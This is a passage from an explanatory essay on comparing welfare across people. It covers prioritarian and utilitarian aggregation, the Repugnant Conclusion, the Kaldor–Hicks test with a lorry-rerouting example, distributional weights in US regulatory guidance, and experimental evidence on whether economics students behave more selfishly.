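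Adler and Decancq begin with an easy case. Two people are equally well off if they have the same preferences and their circumstances are the same in every way that matters to welfare. But commuters and patients differ in both preferences and circumstances, so the executive needs a method that covers such people too.

A familiar way to compare people's welfare is to imagine being each person in turn and ask which life you would prefer, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. Arrow called such judgements "extended sympathy". Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, objects that someone may prefer to be Jill because Jill is noble, which doesn't show that Jill is better off than Ira. And someone who prefers Ira's life because she thinks he is better off must already have compared them in some other way. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, also denies that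 preferences between whole lives can provide the comparison. Mongin and Pivato's doubt about Alice and Cleopatra applies here too, since an executive who loves driving and has never been seriously ill might be bad at imagining the lives of both the commuters and the patients.

Another method, the zero-one rule, puts everyone on the same scale. We assign 1 to the top of each person's preference ranking and 0 to the bottom, and use VNM utilities to place everything in between. Suppose Iris wants little more than a dry house and a garden, while Felix wants a yacht and a title. A medicine would raise Iris from 0.8 to 0.9, and a bonus would raise Felix from 0.3 to 0.5. The rule implies that the bonus does twice as much good as the medicine. It also implies that Felix is much worse off than Iris, even if he lives in a comfortable flat and she is in pain.

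The rule assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. Hausman argues that anyone who identifies welfare with satisfied preferences has to accept this. If Iris and Felix are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so on this view neither is better off than the other. He thinks the rule nevertheless gives ethically unacceptable results, and concludes that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, denies that he has shown the rule to be the only option. She adds that if a theory of welfare has to permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories have difficulty meeting that requirement too.

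The executive could also ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. She would have to assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's, although a stoic and a habitual complainer may use the scale differently. She would also be relying on a theory of welfare. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that the life satisfaction theory of welfare is a type of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. A hedonist would do better to ask people how they feel from hour to hour.

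Few people doubt that a child with a badly burned hand is suffering more than his brother with a stubbed toe, so at least some comparisons of welfare seem possible. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, thinks that rational ethics would have little or no content if we could never compare people's welfare. In closer cases, however, different methods of comparison can give different results, and choosing between them requires a view about what welfare is.

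### Three advisers, one set of facts

Three hypothetical advisers agree on every fact and on how to measure everyone's welfare. One maximises total welfare, another maximises average welfare, and the third, a prioritarian, maximises the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. They face two choices. In the first, two people can have welfare levels of 9 and 1, or 4.5 each. In the second, the future can contain two people at 10 or five people at 5.

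| Option | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, at 9 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Two people, both at 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Two people, both at 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Five people, all at 5 | 25 | 5 | 11.2 |

The adviser who looks at the total and the one who looks at the average both choose 9 and 1, while the prioritarian chooses equality. The adviser who looks at the average prefers the future with two people, and the others prefer the one with five. So no two advisers agree about both choices, although none has made a mistake in maximising.

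The square root produces the prioritarian's result because it rises more and more slowly. Raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. A utilitarian would also favour giving £100 to a poor person over a rich one, because the poor person gains more welfare from it. A prioritarian would favour the worse-off person even if both gained the same amount of welfare. Utilitarians ask why a gain should matter less just because it goes to someone already doing well, when it is just as good for that person. Prioritarians answer that how good something is for a person and how much it matters morally are separate questions.

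Even a prioritarian has to decide how much priority to give the worse off. If the adviser raised welfare to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5 (the square root), she would choose 9 and 1 over 4.5 each, by about 8.2 to 7.7. She also has to know where zero is on the scale. If we add 10 to everyone's welfare, the options become 19 and 11, or 14.5 each. The total is still one unit higher for the unequal option, but the sum of square roots is now higher for it too, by 7.68 to 7.62. When the same people exist either way, a prioritarian therefore needs more information about welfare than a utilitarian does.

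Maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare can favour different choices when a decision affects how many people will ever live, as a policy on housing or fertility treatment might. Both views have implications that most people find hard to accept. Maximising the total favours eleven million people at a welfare of 1, with lives barely worth living, over one million people at 10. Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it, but suppose 100 people have a welfare of 10. Adding 100 people with decent lives at 4 would lower the average to 7, whereas adding one person in agony at −50 would lower it only to about 9.4, so the average view implies that we should create the person in agony if we had to do one or the other.

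The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can avoid every conclusion of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents several of his results, the simplest of which can be illustrated with numbers. The starting population is 100 people at a welfare level of 10. Raising them all to 11 and adding 2,000 people at 1, whose lives are worth living, seems no worse, since nobody has lost anything. Then putting all 2,100 people at 2 seems at least as good, since welfare is perfectly equal and the total is higher. Putting them all at 3 would be better still, so 2,100 people at 3 are better than the original 100 at 10. With large enough numbers, the same steps lead from any very happy population to a better one whose members have lives barely worth living. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to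 reject one of the steps.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for machine learning systems, or bureaucracies that follow rigid rules, to settle this on everyone's behalf when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He suggests leaving some comparisons uncertain. But he proves that leaving only one uncertain isn't enough, because the others still imply an answer to that one.

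### The separateness of persons

Greaves points out that Bentham and Mill gave almost no argument for adding up different people's welfare. Harsanyi's theorem was meant to fill that gap.

Rawls thought utilitarians had applied to society a way of choosing that suits only a single person. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The encyclopedia's entry on welfare remarks, in a different debate, that giving blood feels to its author like a sacrifice, while going to the dentist feels like weighing present pain against future pain. The dentist's patient will enjoy the benefit himself, whereas the donated blood will benefit someone else.

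In the budget case, if enough money moves from the road to the clinic to prevent one more death a year, the 20,000 commuters together lose a little over 29,000 hours a year, or about an hour and a half each. If the money stays with the road, nobody enjoys the total saving, and all those small savings can't compensate the person who dies.

Utilitarians have known about this difficulty since Bentham. In a passage that Binmore quotes, Bentham conceded that one man's happiness will never be another's, and compared adding the two to adding 20 apples to 20 pears. But he said that political reasoning would come to a standstill if we refused to add them.

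Later utilitarians reply that adding people's welfare doesn't require us to imagine society as one person. Each commuter's hour and each patient's life count because that person matters, and utilitarians count the loser's loss in full. And if we prohibited every policy whose losers go uncompensated, a council could hardly build or close anything. Parfit also suggested that if what makes someone the same person over time is less deep than we usually think, the difference between two people may matter less than Rawls supposed.

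These replies answer the charge of confusion well, but they don't show that many small gains can outweigh one large loss. Someone could give every person full consideration and still compare losses one at a time, setting a life against an hour and a half. That approach also has unattractive results. Death is worse than blindness, so we would have to save one person from dying even if this meant letting a million people go blind. Most people want to add up people's losses in some cases but not in others, and it is hard to find a principle that separates the two kinds of case.

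### Deciding without calculating

A utilitarian who had settled all this might still have good reason not to calculate. Critics told Mill that nobody has time to work out an act's effects on general happiness before acting. He answered that sailors don't do the astronomy at sea, because they take an almanac with the calculations already done. In the same way, people can rely on rules against lying and stealing that draw on long experience of their effects.

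In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales explicitly distinguished a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. Utilitarianism may be true as a standard even if trying to apply it to every choice would work badly. Someone might also meet the standard without thinking about it. Mill says that a person who saves another from drowning does what is right even if he does it only in the hope of being paid, so an executive who builds an excellent clinic for her fee could be doing what utilitarianism requires.

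Calculating case by case can do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital manager has to decide whether to tell patients the truth. In 5 out of every 100 cases a lie would do 10 units of good, and in the other 95 it would do 20 units of harm. If she judges each case separately and lies in all 5 exceptions but also in 10 cases where she shouldn't, she does 50 units of good and 200 of harm. She would have done better never to lie. If she made only 2 such mistakes, the good would slightly outweigh the harm, by 50 units to 40. A better forecaster therefore has more reason to calculate. Someone who overestimates her forecasting ability can do a lot of harm, especially if patients find out and stop believing their doctors.

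Peter Railton argued in 1984 that constant calculation can also spoil what it is meant to promote. In his example, Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. When Linda seems depressed, Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have helped a charity dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Donating the money might have done more good that time. But if Juan were the kind of person who would skip the visit, he might have a worse marriage and do less good over his life. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" acts from love or friendship most of the time, but would change his ways if he came to believe that living this way made things worse overall.

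In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral reasoning into two levels. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when we violate them. At the critical level, we ask which principles would have the best results if people like us accepted them, and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. Real people are short of time and information and biased in their own favour, so they need the simple principles.

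Bernard Williams doubted that people could keep Hare's intuitive and critical levels of moral thinking separate. A nurse who came to see her loyalty to patients as a useful device might stop feeling it when it became inconvenient, which is when patients most need it. Hare's supporters can reply that people often examine a commitment in a quiet moment without weakening it, as parents do when they wonder whether they are too attached to their children.

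### What economic competence contributes

Economic competence helps most with forecasting, costs, incentives and logistics. The executive may realise that a wider road will attract new traffic and that the six-minute saving will shrink within a few years. She may notice that paying doctors by the appointment will lead them to keep appointments short, or make sure the clinic doesn't run out of medicines. If she could provide the same care for a tenth less, the full £40 million would prevent between 16 and 17 deaths a year instead of 15. These are large moral benefits, and a council that ignored her advice would have to explain why it let people die by running the project badly.

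But none of these skills would help her decide whether the drowsy patients are better off, whether the frogs count, how many extra points the worst-off should get, or whether 20,000 small delays can together be worse than a death. Her knowledge of what people choose would be good evidence about their welfare if a desire theory were true, and some economists treat what people are willing to pay as a measure of welfare. She would still need a reason to believe the theory, and she couldn't get one by observing more choices.

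## Does expertise in economics include judging what is good for society?

The council might decide that it needs an economist more than a retired executive. Economists advise governments about roads, hospitals and tariffs, so skill at economic analysis seems more likely than success in business to include some sense of what is good for a town. Economists have disagreed for more than a century about whether it does.

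### Robbins and the Brahmin

Sidgwick, who wrote an economics textbook as well as *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that an economist could study how perfectly free competition would set prices and wages without recommending such competition. It was the easiest case to analyse. Schliesser adds in *The Separation of Economics from Virtue* that Sidgwick wanted a body of theory that all economists could accept, because governments have little reason to listen to experts who can't agree.

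Many economists went on recommending policies. A popular argument for taxing the rich to help the poor was that an extra pound matters less to people the more they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, attacked this argument in 1932, arguing that people's choices can't show that one person gains more than another loses. Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* quotes Robbins's statement that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations".

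Mises Wire points out that Robbins didn't say comparisons between people are meaningless, though he is often reported as saying so. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins (1938) called the practical implications of his dispute with other economists "very slender". He told a story about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and preferred to count people equally, but he didn't see how to prove him wrong by the methods that settle scientific disagreements.

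The story mixes two questions. The first is whether the Brahmin really feels more happiness, which is a question about his mind. It may be hard to answer, but some kind of evidence could bear on it. The second is the moral question of whether his happiness matters more than an equal amount of someone else's. Robbins had a stronger case on the moral question, and Mongin reports that fewer economists now regard all comparisons of welfare as value judgements.

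### Winners who could pay

Without comparing different people's welfare, economists can still recommend changes that help somebody and harm nobody, but very few changes do that. Roy Harrod gave the example of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Parliament repealed them in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. If Robbins was right, it seemed that no economist could call the repeal an improvement.

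Nicholas Kaldor proposed a solution in 1939. After the repeal of the Corn Laws, the government could have taxed the people who gained from cheaper bread, repaid the landowners in full, and still left the bread-buyers better off. An economist could therefore say that repeal had made the country richer, and leave politicians to decide whether to repay anyone. John Hicks developed the idea in the same year. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, as economists now call it, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. To apply the test, an economist needs to know only how much each person would pay for the change or accept as compensation for it.

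In 1943, in a passage that Schliesser quotes, the economist George Stigler wrote that the new welfare economists claimed to judge policies "without entering a dangerous quagmire of value judgments". He was sceptical, and wondered whether they could convince anyone but other economists.

The test also has a logical defect, which Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose that under one plan Ann would have two loaves and Bob one cheese, while under another Ann would have one loaf and Bob two cheeses. Both prefer a loaf and a cheese to two loaves or two cheeses. If the town moves from the first plan to the second, Bob could give Ann a cheese. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and he would still have the one cheese he started with, so the move passes the test. If the town moves back, Ann could give Bob a loaf. He would then have a loaf and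 a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would still have one loaf. That move passes too, so by this test each plan is an improvement on the other.

### Lorries on Canal Street

Even a clear answer from the test may be a bad one. Suppose a council can keep lorries off Hill Street by sending them along Canal Street. One hundred people live on each street. The residents of Hill Street each earn £100,000 a year and would pay £300 a year for the quiet. The residents of Canal Street each earn £20,000 a year and would need £200 a year to accept the lorries. Hill Street's residents gain £30,000 a year in total and Canal Street's lose £20,000, so the scheme passes the test by £10,000.

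Now suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage changes in income make equal differences to welfare. To a Hill Street resident, the quiet is worth 0.3% of income, which raises the logarithm by about 0.003. To a Canal Street resident, the lorries are as bad as losing 1% of income, which lowers it by about 0.010. The hundred gains add up to about 0.3 and the hundred losses to about 1.0.

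| | Hill Street | Canal Street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | +£30,000 | −£20,000 | +£10,000 |
| Welfare (logarithm of income) | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The scheme produces a benefit of £10,000 a year measured in money, but it reduces total welfare. Hill Street's residents win the money test partly because they have more money to offer, and they may mind the lorries less than Canal Street's residents do.

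If each Hill Street resident actually pays a Canal Street neighbour £250 a year, everyone ends up £50 better off, and nobody has to compare one person's welfare with another's. But the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that such a payment be possible. A council that approves the scheme without the payment needs some other reason to think that a £300 gain for a rich resident justifies a £200 loss for a poor one.

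### Weighting the pounds

One remedy is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight before adding them up. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, an extra pound does five times as much good for someone with a fifth of the income. With a weight of 1 for Hill Street and 5 for Canal Street, Canal Street's £20,000 loss counts as £100,000, and the scheme fails because weighted losses exceed gains by £70,000.

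A common formula for the weight is

(reference income ÷ person's income)^η

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When η is 0, every pound counts equally. When η is 1, we get the logarithmic weights. When it is 1.4, a pound on Canal Street counts for about 9.5 times a pound on Hill Street. The council may not need an exact figure, because the scheme fails whenever the Canal Street weight is more than 1.5, which means any η above about 0.25.

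Economists can look for evidence about η, for example in how much people pay for insurance, although how cautious people are about risk isn't the same as how much money improves their lives. But they can't use this evidence to settle whether to give extra priority to people who are badly off. A prioritarian might agree that a pound does five times as much good on Canal Street and still give it a weight of 8 instead of 5.

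The United States government briefly encouraged such weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists among the new options weights based on the marginal utility of income, meaning the welfare a person gets from a little more money. Agencies never had to use them. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, rescinded the companion guidance on federal programmes and reinstated its 1992 version.

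Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, but it contains no method for weighting those gains and losses in the total. An agency that followed it could report Canal Street's losses in one section and a benefit of $10,000 in another. One administration had introduced the weights and the next removed them, though both had much the same economic research available.

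### Every dollar counts the same

Arnold Harberger's *Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics* (1971) is the best-known defence of unweighted totals. It proposes that economists should normally add up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them, as they do when they calculate national income. A shared convention makes studies easier to check and compare. If analysts chose their own weights, one could approve a dam and another reject it on the same facts, and a minister could hire an analyst whose weights supported the decision he wanted.

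Harberger also worried that weights would justify waste. If Canal Street's gains get a weight of 5, a project passes if it costs Hill Street £100 and delivers £21 to Canal Street, even though £79 is lost. The tax system can usually transfer money with smaller losses. So the government should choose the projects with the largest total benefit, then use taxes and benefits to share it out. Hicks had hoped that redistribution might hardly be necessary, because almost everyone would probably gain over a long series of such projects.

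Hicks's hope is reasonable if the losers are different people each time. But Hill Street's residents can outbid Canal Street's for quiet, clean air and parks, so the same people may keep losing under an unweighted test. The tax argument also depends on someone changing the taxes, which a town council may not have the power to do. If the council can't compensate Canal Street, it has to either approve the lorry scheme without compensation or reject it.

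Harberger's proposal also leaves open how to judge the taxes themselves. If a government moves $1,000 from one household to another, an unweighted analysis shows no net benefit, and a net loss once it includes the cost of collecting the money. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a complaint by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires gives little useful guidance on rules about taxes and transfers. Harberger could accept this, since he wanted politicians to decide on redistribution. But an unweighted total can't show on its own that a project is good for society, because the redistribution he left to politicians may never happen.

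Counting pounds equally also weights people's welfare. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, an adviser who adds up pounds gives a Canal Street resident's welfare a fifth of the weight of a Hill Street resident's. She may have good practical reasons for doing this, but she can't defend it as treating everyone's welfare alike.

### The mechanic's advice

In March 2018 a panel of economists considered whether new tariffs on steel and aluminium would "improve Americans' welfare". Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist, answered no, explaining that free trade almost always raises national income. Barnes objects that Hart answered a question about welfare with a claim about income. To reach his conclusion, Hart had to assume that a gain in national income makes Americans better off even if a minority lose heavily. Nothing in economics establishes that assumption, and many Americans reject it.

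Barnes compares economists who let their own values shape their advice with a mechanic called Jack. Jill asks Jack which of two cars would suit her better. He knows the foreign one would, but he recommends the American one because he believes Americans should buy American cars. His patriotism doesn't come from his knowledge of engines, and Jill doesn't share it, so he has used her trust to make her act on his values. Barnes concludes that an expert's recommendation should rest only on reasons that come from the expertise or that the people being advised accept.

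Hart's case is milder than Jack's because Hart stated his reason openly, where anyone could dispute it, while Jack hid his. But most people who read that nearly every economist on a panel opposes a tariff won't look for the missing premise, and may well think the matter is scientifically settled.

Barnes's example of Paul Volcker has higher stakes. Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979 and raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Unemployment reached 23% in the car industry and 29% among steelworkers. Volcker told a journalist that the policy was somehow in the interest of the country, and "even of these people". Barnes thinks that elected representatives should have decided whether to harm some people so badly to spare many others a smaller harm. Volcker's office did give him the power to set monetary policy, so his authority didn't rest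 on expertise alone. But his training could help him much more with predicting how many steelworkers would lose their jobs than with deciding whether lower inflation was worth it.

Some of Barnes's complaints are really about bad forecasts. Many economists expected workers to move to where there were jobs when their factories closed, but large numbers stayed because they wanted to live near their families. Barnes says economists made this mistake because they relied on market choices, which had never revealed how much people cared about staying. In 2019 Paul Krugman, a prominent advocate of free trade, admitted that he had underestimated the harm to some workers, an error that better economics might have corrected.

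Paul Romer wants economists to refuse to answer when officials ask them questions of right and wrong. In a passage quoted in *Pretend Economists*, he says that no economist has privileged insight into such questions, and he calls those who claim otherwise "frauds". He also thinks these economists open the profession to corruption. For example, an industry that wants a tariff removed would presumably pay well for an economist who could present its wishes as a scientific result.

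Governments may listen to economists for reasons that have little to do with moral insight. Fourcade (2018), in *Economics*, suggests that part of economists' influence comes from measuring things in money. This lets them compare very different policies precisely and connects them with people who want to make or save money. Both would make economists useful to a finance minister, but neither is a reason to trust their judgement about fairness.

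### If you think that, then do this

Economists can answer many of these criticisms by stating their values as conditions. Barnes himself says Hart might have said that if we agree a gain for most people can justify a serious loss for a few, then free trade is good policy. An adviser could tell the council that the lorry scheme is worth £10,000 a year if every pound counts equally, but does more harm than good if a pound on Canal Street counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a pound elsewhere. The councillors can then argue about how much a pound on Canal Street should count, which is what they disagree about.

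Such advice is easy to accept when a decision depends on one or two values. The budget for the road and the clinic depends on many more, including judgements about what welfare is, whose welfare counts and how to compare small benefits with deaths. Nobody could use a report that listed every combination, so the adviser would have to choose which ones to show, and her choice could steer the council even if she recommended nothing. She can reduce this risk by asking the councillors which values they want her to test.

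A different defence is that people disagree about values less than they think. Milton Friedman, in a passage of his Nobel lecture that Schliesser quotes, blamed inflation and high unemployment on mistaken beliefs about the effects of policies rather than on differences in values. If he was right, better economics would end most political arguments. It may end those where a different policy would make everyone better off, but it can't settle the argument about the lorries, because residents of both streets could accept every figure in the table and still want the lorries to use the other street.

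### Whom does the planner speak for?

Textbooks on welfare economics often imagine a social planner, a benevolent ruler who ranks every policy by its effect on society and has the power to carry out the best one. Economists work out what the planner should do. In *The Behavioural Economist and the Social Planner* (2013), Robert Sugden asked who this advice is for, since no such ruler exists. An economist who takes the planner's point of view has to supply the planner's values herself, and can then easily present them as society's.

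Sugden would prefer economists to address citizens directly. They could look for arrangements that each person has reason to accept from their own point of view, an approach rooted in the idea of a social contract. An economist who took this approach to the lorry scheme would suggest the £250 payment, because both streets gain when it is included. Without the payment, she could give Canal Street no reason to accept the scheme.

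This approach avoids imposing anyone's weights, but its results depend heavily on where people start. Suppose the lorries already use Canal Street, and the council is considering moving them to Hill Street. Canal Street's residents would pay about £200 each to have the lorries moved, while Hill Street's would want about £300 each to accept them. No deal is possible, so the lorries stay on Canal Street, although moving them would raise total welfare if welfare follows the logarithm of income. People with little to offer do badly under this approach for much the same reason as in Gauthier's theory.

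Defenders of the planner can say it is only a way of stating assumptions. An economist who says "a planner who gives Canal Street a weight of 5 would reject the scheme" is giving conditional advice, and a councillor who prefers a weight of 1 can ignore it. Sugden's objection applies when the economist drops the condition and tells the town what it ought to want.

### What an economist can assert

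Mongin offers a more exact test. An economist makes a value judgement only if her statement uses an evaluative word, such as "good" or "just", and she sincerely asserts it. An actor playing Hamlet speaks Hamlet's lines without judging anything, and an economist who writes "the council believes that the clinic is a better use of money" is reporting the council's judgement.

In the lorry example, the economist can assert "Hill Street would pay £30,000 in total" as a fact, because it contains no evaluative word. She can also assert "If a scheme that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test is good, this scheme is good" without thinking the scheme good, because she hasn't accepted the condition, even though the sentence contains the word "good". If she said "The scheme is good for the town" and meant it, she would be making a value judgement.

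Other statements are harder to classify. Mongin gives the example of two people who agree that a family has enough food, basic schooling and health care, and nothing more. They disagree about whether the family is living in poverty because only one of them thinks this is a tolerable way to live, so the word "poverty" both describes and evaluates. Similarly, an economist who calls the lorry scheme "efficient" may mean only that it passes the money test, while the councillors think she is praising it.

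Mongin concludes that economists make many value judgements, often without noticing, and that they are entitled to make them. His example is Friedman's recommendation that the money supply grow at a steady rate. Arguing for this rule meant weighing the harm of long-run inflation against a temporary rise in employment, which is a value judgement. Mongin is glad that nobody stopped the debate by insisting that economists must take goals as given.

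This puts him at odds with Robbins, but not necessarily with Romer and Barnes, because being entitled to make a judgement doesn't oblige anyone else to accept it. Mongin also says that when economists call a policy good, they usually mean good as economic policy, after considering only some of the things that matter. A moral verdict must also consider the rest, including any promises the council has made.

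The council's economist can therefore state as an expert what each street would pay, how the total changes under different weights, and whether the scheme is consistent with the council's earlier decisions. If the councillors ask her what the weight should be, she can tell them what she thinks and why. They should judge her reasons as they would any other resident's, though she may have spent longer thinking about the question than most.

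## Are more rational or economically trained people better moral judges?

A councillor might argue that people who reason about trade-offs for a living, as the economist does, may judge moral questions better than other residents. To test this, psychologists would first need to know the right answers to those questions. The council can use later figures to check the economist's forecast that the clinic will prevent 15 deaths a year, but nothing that happens later will show whether she was right that a pound on Canal Street should count five times as much as a pound on Hill Street.

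Researchers therefore measure substitutes for good moral judgement, such as how generous people are with money, how consistent their choices are, and how far they agree with a moral theory, usually utilitarianism. All of these can mislead. Generosity shows how people act, but a student who keeps all the money may know that he ought to share it. The sadistic landlord would do well on a test of consistency, and agreement with utilitarianism is a sign of good judgement only if utilitarianism is true.

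### Economics students and the common pot

The best-known experiments concern economic training. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, gave each participant 225 tokens and told them they belonged to a group of 80. A token in a private account paid its owner one cent. A token in the group account paid about 2.2 cents, split equally between all 80 members whether or not they had contributed. For each token contributed, a participant gave up one cent and got back about 0.03 of a cent. Each member would earn $4.95 if everyone contributed all their tokens and $2.25 if no one contributed any, but any one member could earn more than $4.95 by keeping their own tokens while the others contributed.

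In the basic version, 32 high-school students put 42% of their tokens into the group account, and in most variations on the experiment the contribution was between 40% and 60%. When Marwell and Ames ran it with 32 economics students in their first term of graduate school, the students contributed 20%. The economics students were also about half as likely as the others to say that fairness had concerned them. When asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of them refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify.

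The two groups differed in more than their subject. The graduate students were older, and Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) point out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that they were probably mostly men, who tend to cooperate less in such games. The graduate students' tokens were also worth twice as much, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because high-school students who played a second time for doubled stakes still gave 47%, though contributions fell to about a third when Marwell and Ames multiplied the stakes by five. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, also mentions a failed attempt to replicate the finding.

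Frank and his colleagues had students play a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two farmers faced over their drain, for payments of up to $3. Over 267 games, economics students defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. The gap was about 17 percentage points after adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game. But it nearly disappeared in the version where players could promise each other to cooperate, in which economics students defected 28.6% of the time and other students 25.9%. Nobody could enforce the promises or find out who had broken them, so most of the economics students who made them seem to have felt bound by their word.

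Outside the laboratory the evidence is less consistent. Frank and his colleagues also sent questionnaires to 1,245 American professors and received 576 usable replies. Of the economists, 9.3% reported giving nothing to charity, against 1.1% to 4.2% in other groups of disciplines. Yet the economists reported slightly more volunteering than average. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen distrusted both games and questionnaires, so for *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996) they left addressed envelopes containing cash in university classrooms. People returned 56% of the envelopes left in economics classes and 31% of those in other classes. The experiment used only 64 envelopes, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that economics students are generally less honest.

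### Selection or training

If economics students do behave more selfishly, studying economics may have changed them, or the subject may attract people who are already more selfish. Frank and his colleagues thought training played some part. In games without promises, the defection rate among students of other subjects was 53.7% in the first two years of university and 40.2% in the last two. Among economics students it hardly differed, at 73.7% and 70.0%. They admitted this evidence was weaker than their evidence that economics students differ from others. The older and younger students were different people, and those who stay in economics to the end may not be typical of those who start.

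A better method is to follow the same students over time. Suppose economics students give away £4.00 on average in September and £3.50 in December, while nutrition students give away £5.00 and then £4.50. The economics students give less in both months, but giving falls by 50p in both groups, so we have no reason to blame the economics course. Economists call this comparison of changes "difference-in-differences".

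Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a term, using games with real payments. The students came from four intermediate microeconomics courses and a nutrition course. The researchers chose microeconomics because it exposes undergraduates most intensively to models of self-interested people (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The economics students started out slightly less generous and much keener on markets than the nutrition students. Over the term, the economics courses had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected other people to be.

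Evidence from real donations also suggests selection, meaning that the difference between economists and others comes from who chooses the subject. Frey and Meier (2003) reached this conclusion after studying giving to two social funds at the University of Zurich. The psychologist Adam Grant cites a Swiss study of more than 28,000 students, in which 62% of economics students and 69% of other students gave at least once to help students in need. There was already a gap before their first lectures, when the figures were 71% and 75%.

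*University students, economics education, and self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023), a review of 29 studies, concluded that students of economics and business are more self-interested than others. Findings varied, and a few studies found economics students more cooperative. Most of the studies compared different students at a single time, so they were poorly suited to detecting an effect of training. Miragaya-Casillas et al. (2025) followed business and law students through a microeconomics course and found differences due mainly to selection, with no evidence that the course caused them.

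Whether studying economics makes people more selfish is still unsettled. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared students of business administration and social work in their first and final terms, and found signs of both selection and training among the business students. Their study covers a whole degree, which might have effects that a single course doesn't. But it compares separate cohorts, so it shares the weakness of the earlier comparison between younger and older students. The claim that economics students are more selfish in games has held up fairly well, but the case that studying economics makes them so has become much weaker.

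### Less fair or less trusting?

Selfish choices can also come from a low opinion of other people. Gerlach tested this with 165 students at a British university. Each decided how much of £12 to offer another student, knowing that a third student could pay £2 to change the split. On average, economics students offered £2.83, arts students £4.75 and science students £4.79.

Gerlach then examined why the economics students made lower offers. When students explained their offers, 48% of the economists mentioned fairness, against 59% of the scientists and 67% of the arts students, but with samples of this size the differences could easily have been chance. The groups also had similar ideas of what a fair offer would be. However, the economics students expected lower offers from other people, and these expectations statistically accounted for their own lower offers. They seem to have shared the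 other students' standard of fairness but felt less obliged to follow it because they expected less fairness from other people.

Pessimism can't be the whole explanation, though, because economics students were also more likely to say they would defect in a prisoner's dilemma even if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate. Frank and his colleagues put this question to 31 students in an advanced economics course, and 18 of them (58%) said they would defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects. The question was hypothetical and the class was small.

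The distinction matters to a council choosing an adviser. An economist who underestimates how many residents will volunteer at the clinic has made a forecasting error that evidence can correct. One who expects them to volunteer but sees no reason to do her share has different values, which better data wouldn't change.

### Consistent choices at Yale

In *The distributional preferences of an elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues measured consistency and values in the same people. They compared about 200 students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful positions, with about 1,000 members of a varied panel of Americans. Each participant made 50 decisions about dividing money with an anonymous person, and the cost of giving changed each time.

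In a simplified version, you have $60, and each dollar you give up provides the other person with either $2 or 50 cents. If you want equal shares, you'll give up $20 when giving is cheap, leaving you each with $40, and $40 when it is expensive, leaving you each with $20. If you want the largest total, you'll give up everything when giving is cheap, since the other person then gets $120, and nothing when it is expensive. People who care about equality therefore spend more on others as giving becomes more expensive, while people who care about the total spend less. If you always keep the $60, you care only about yourself.

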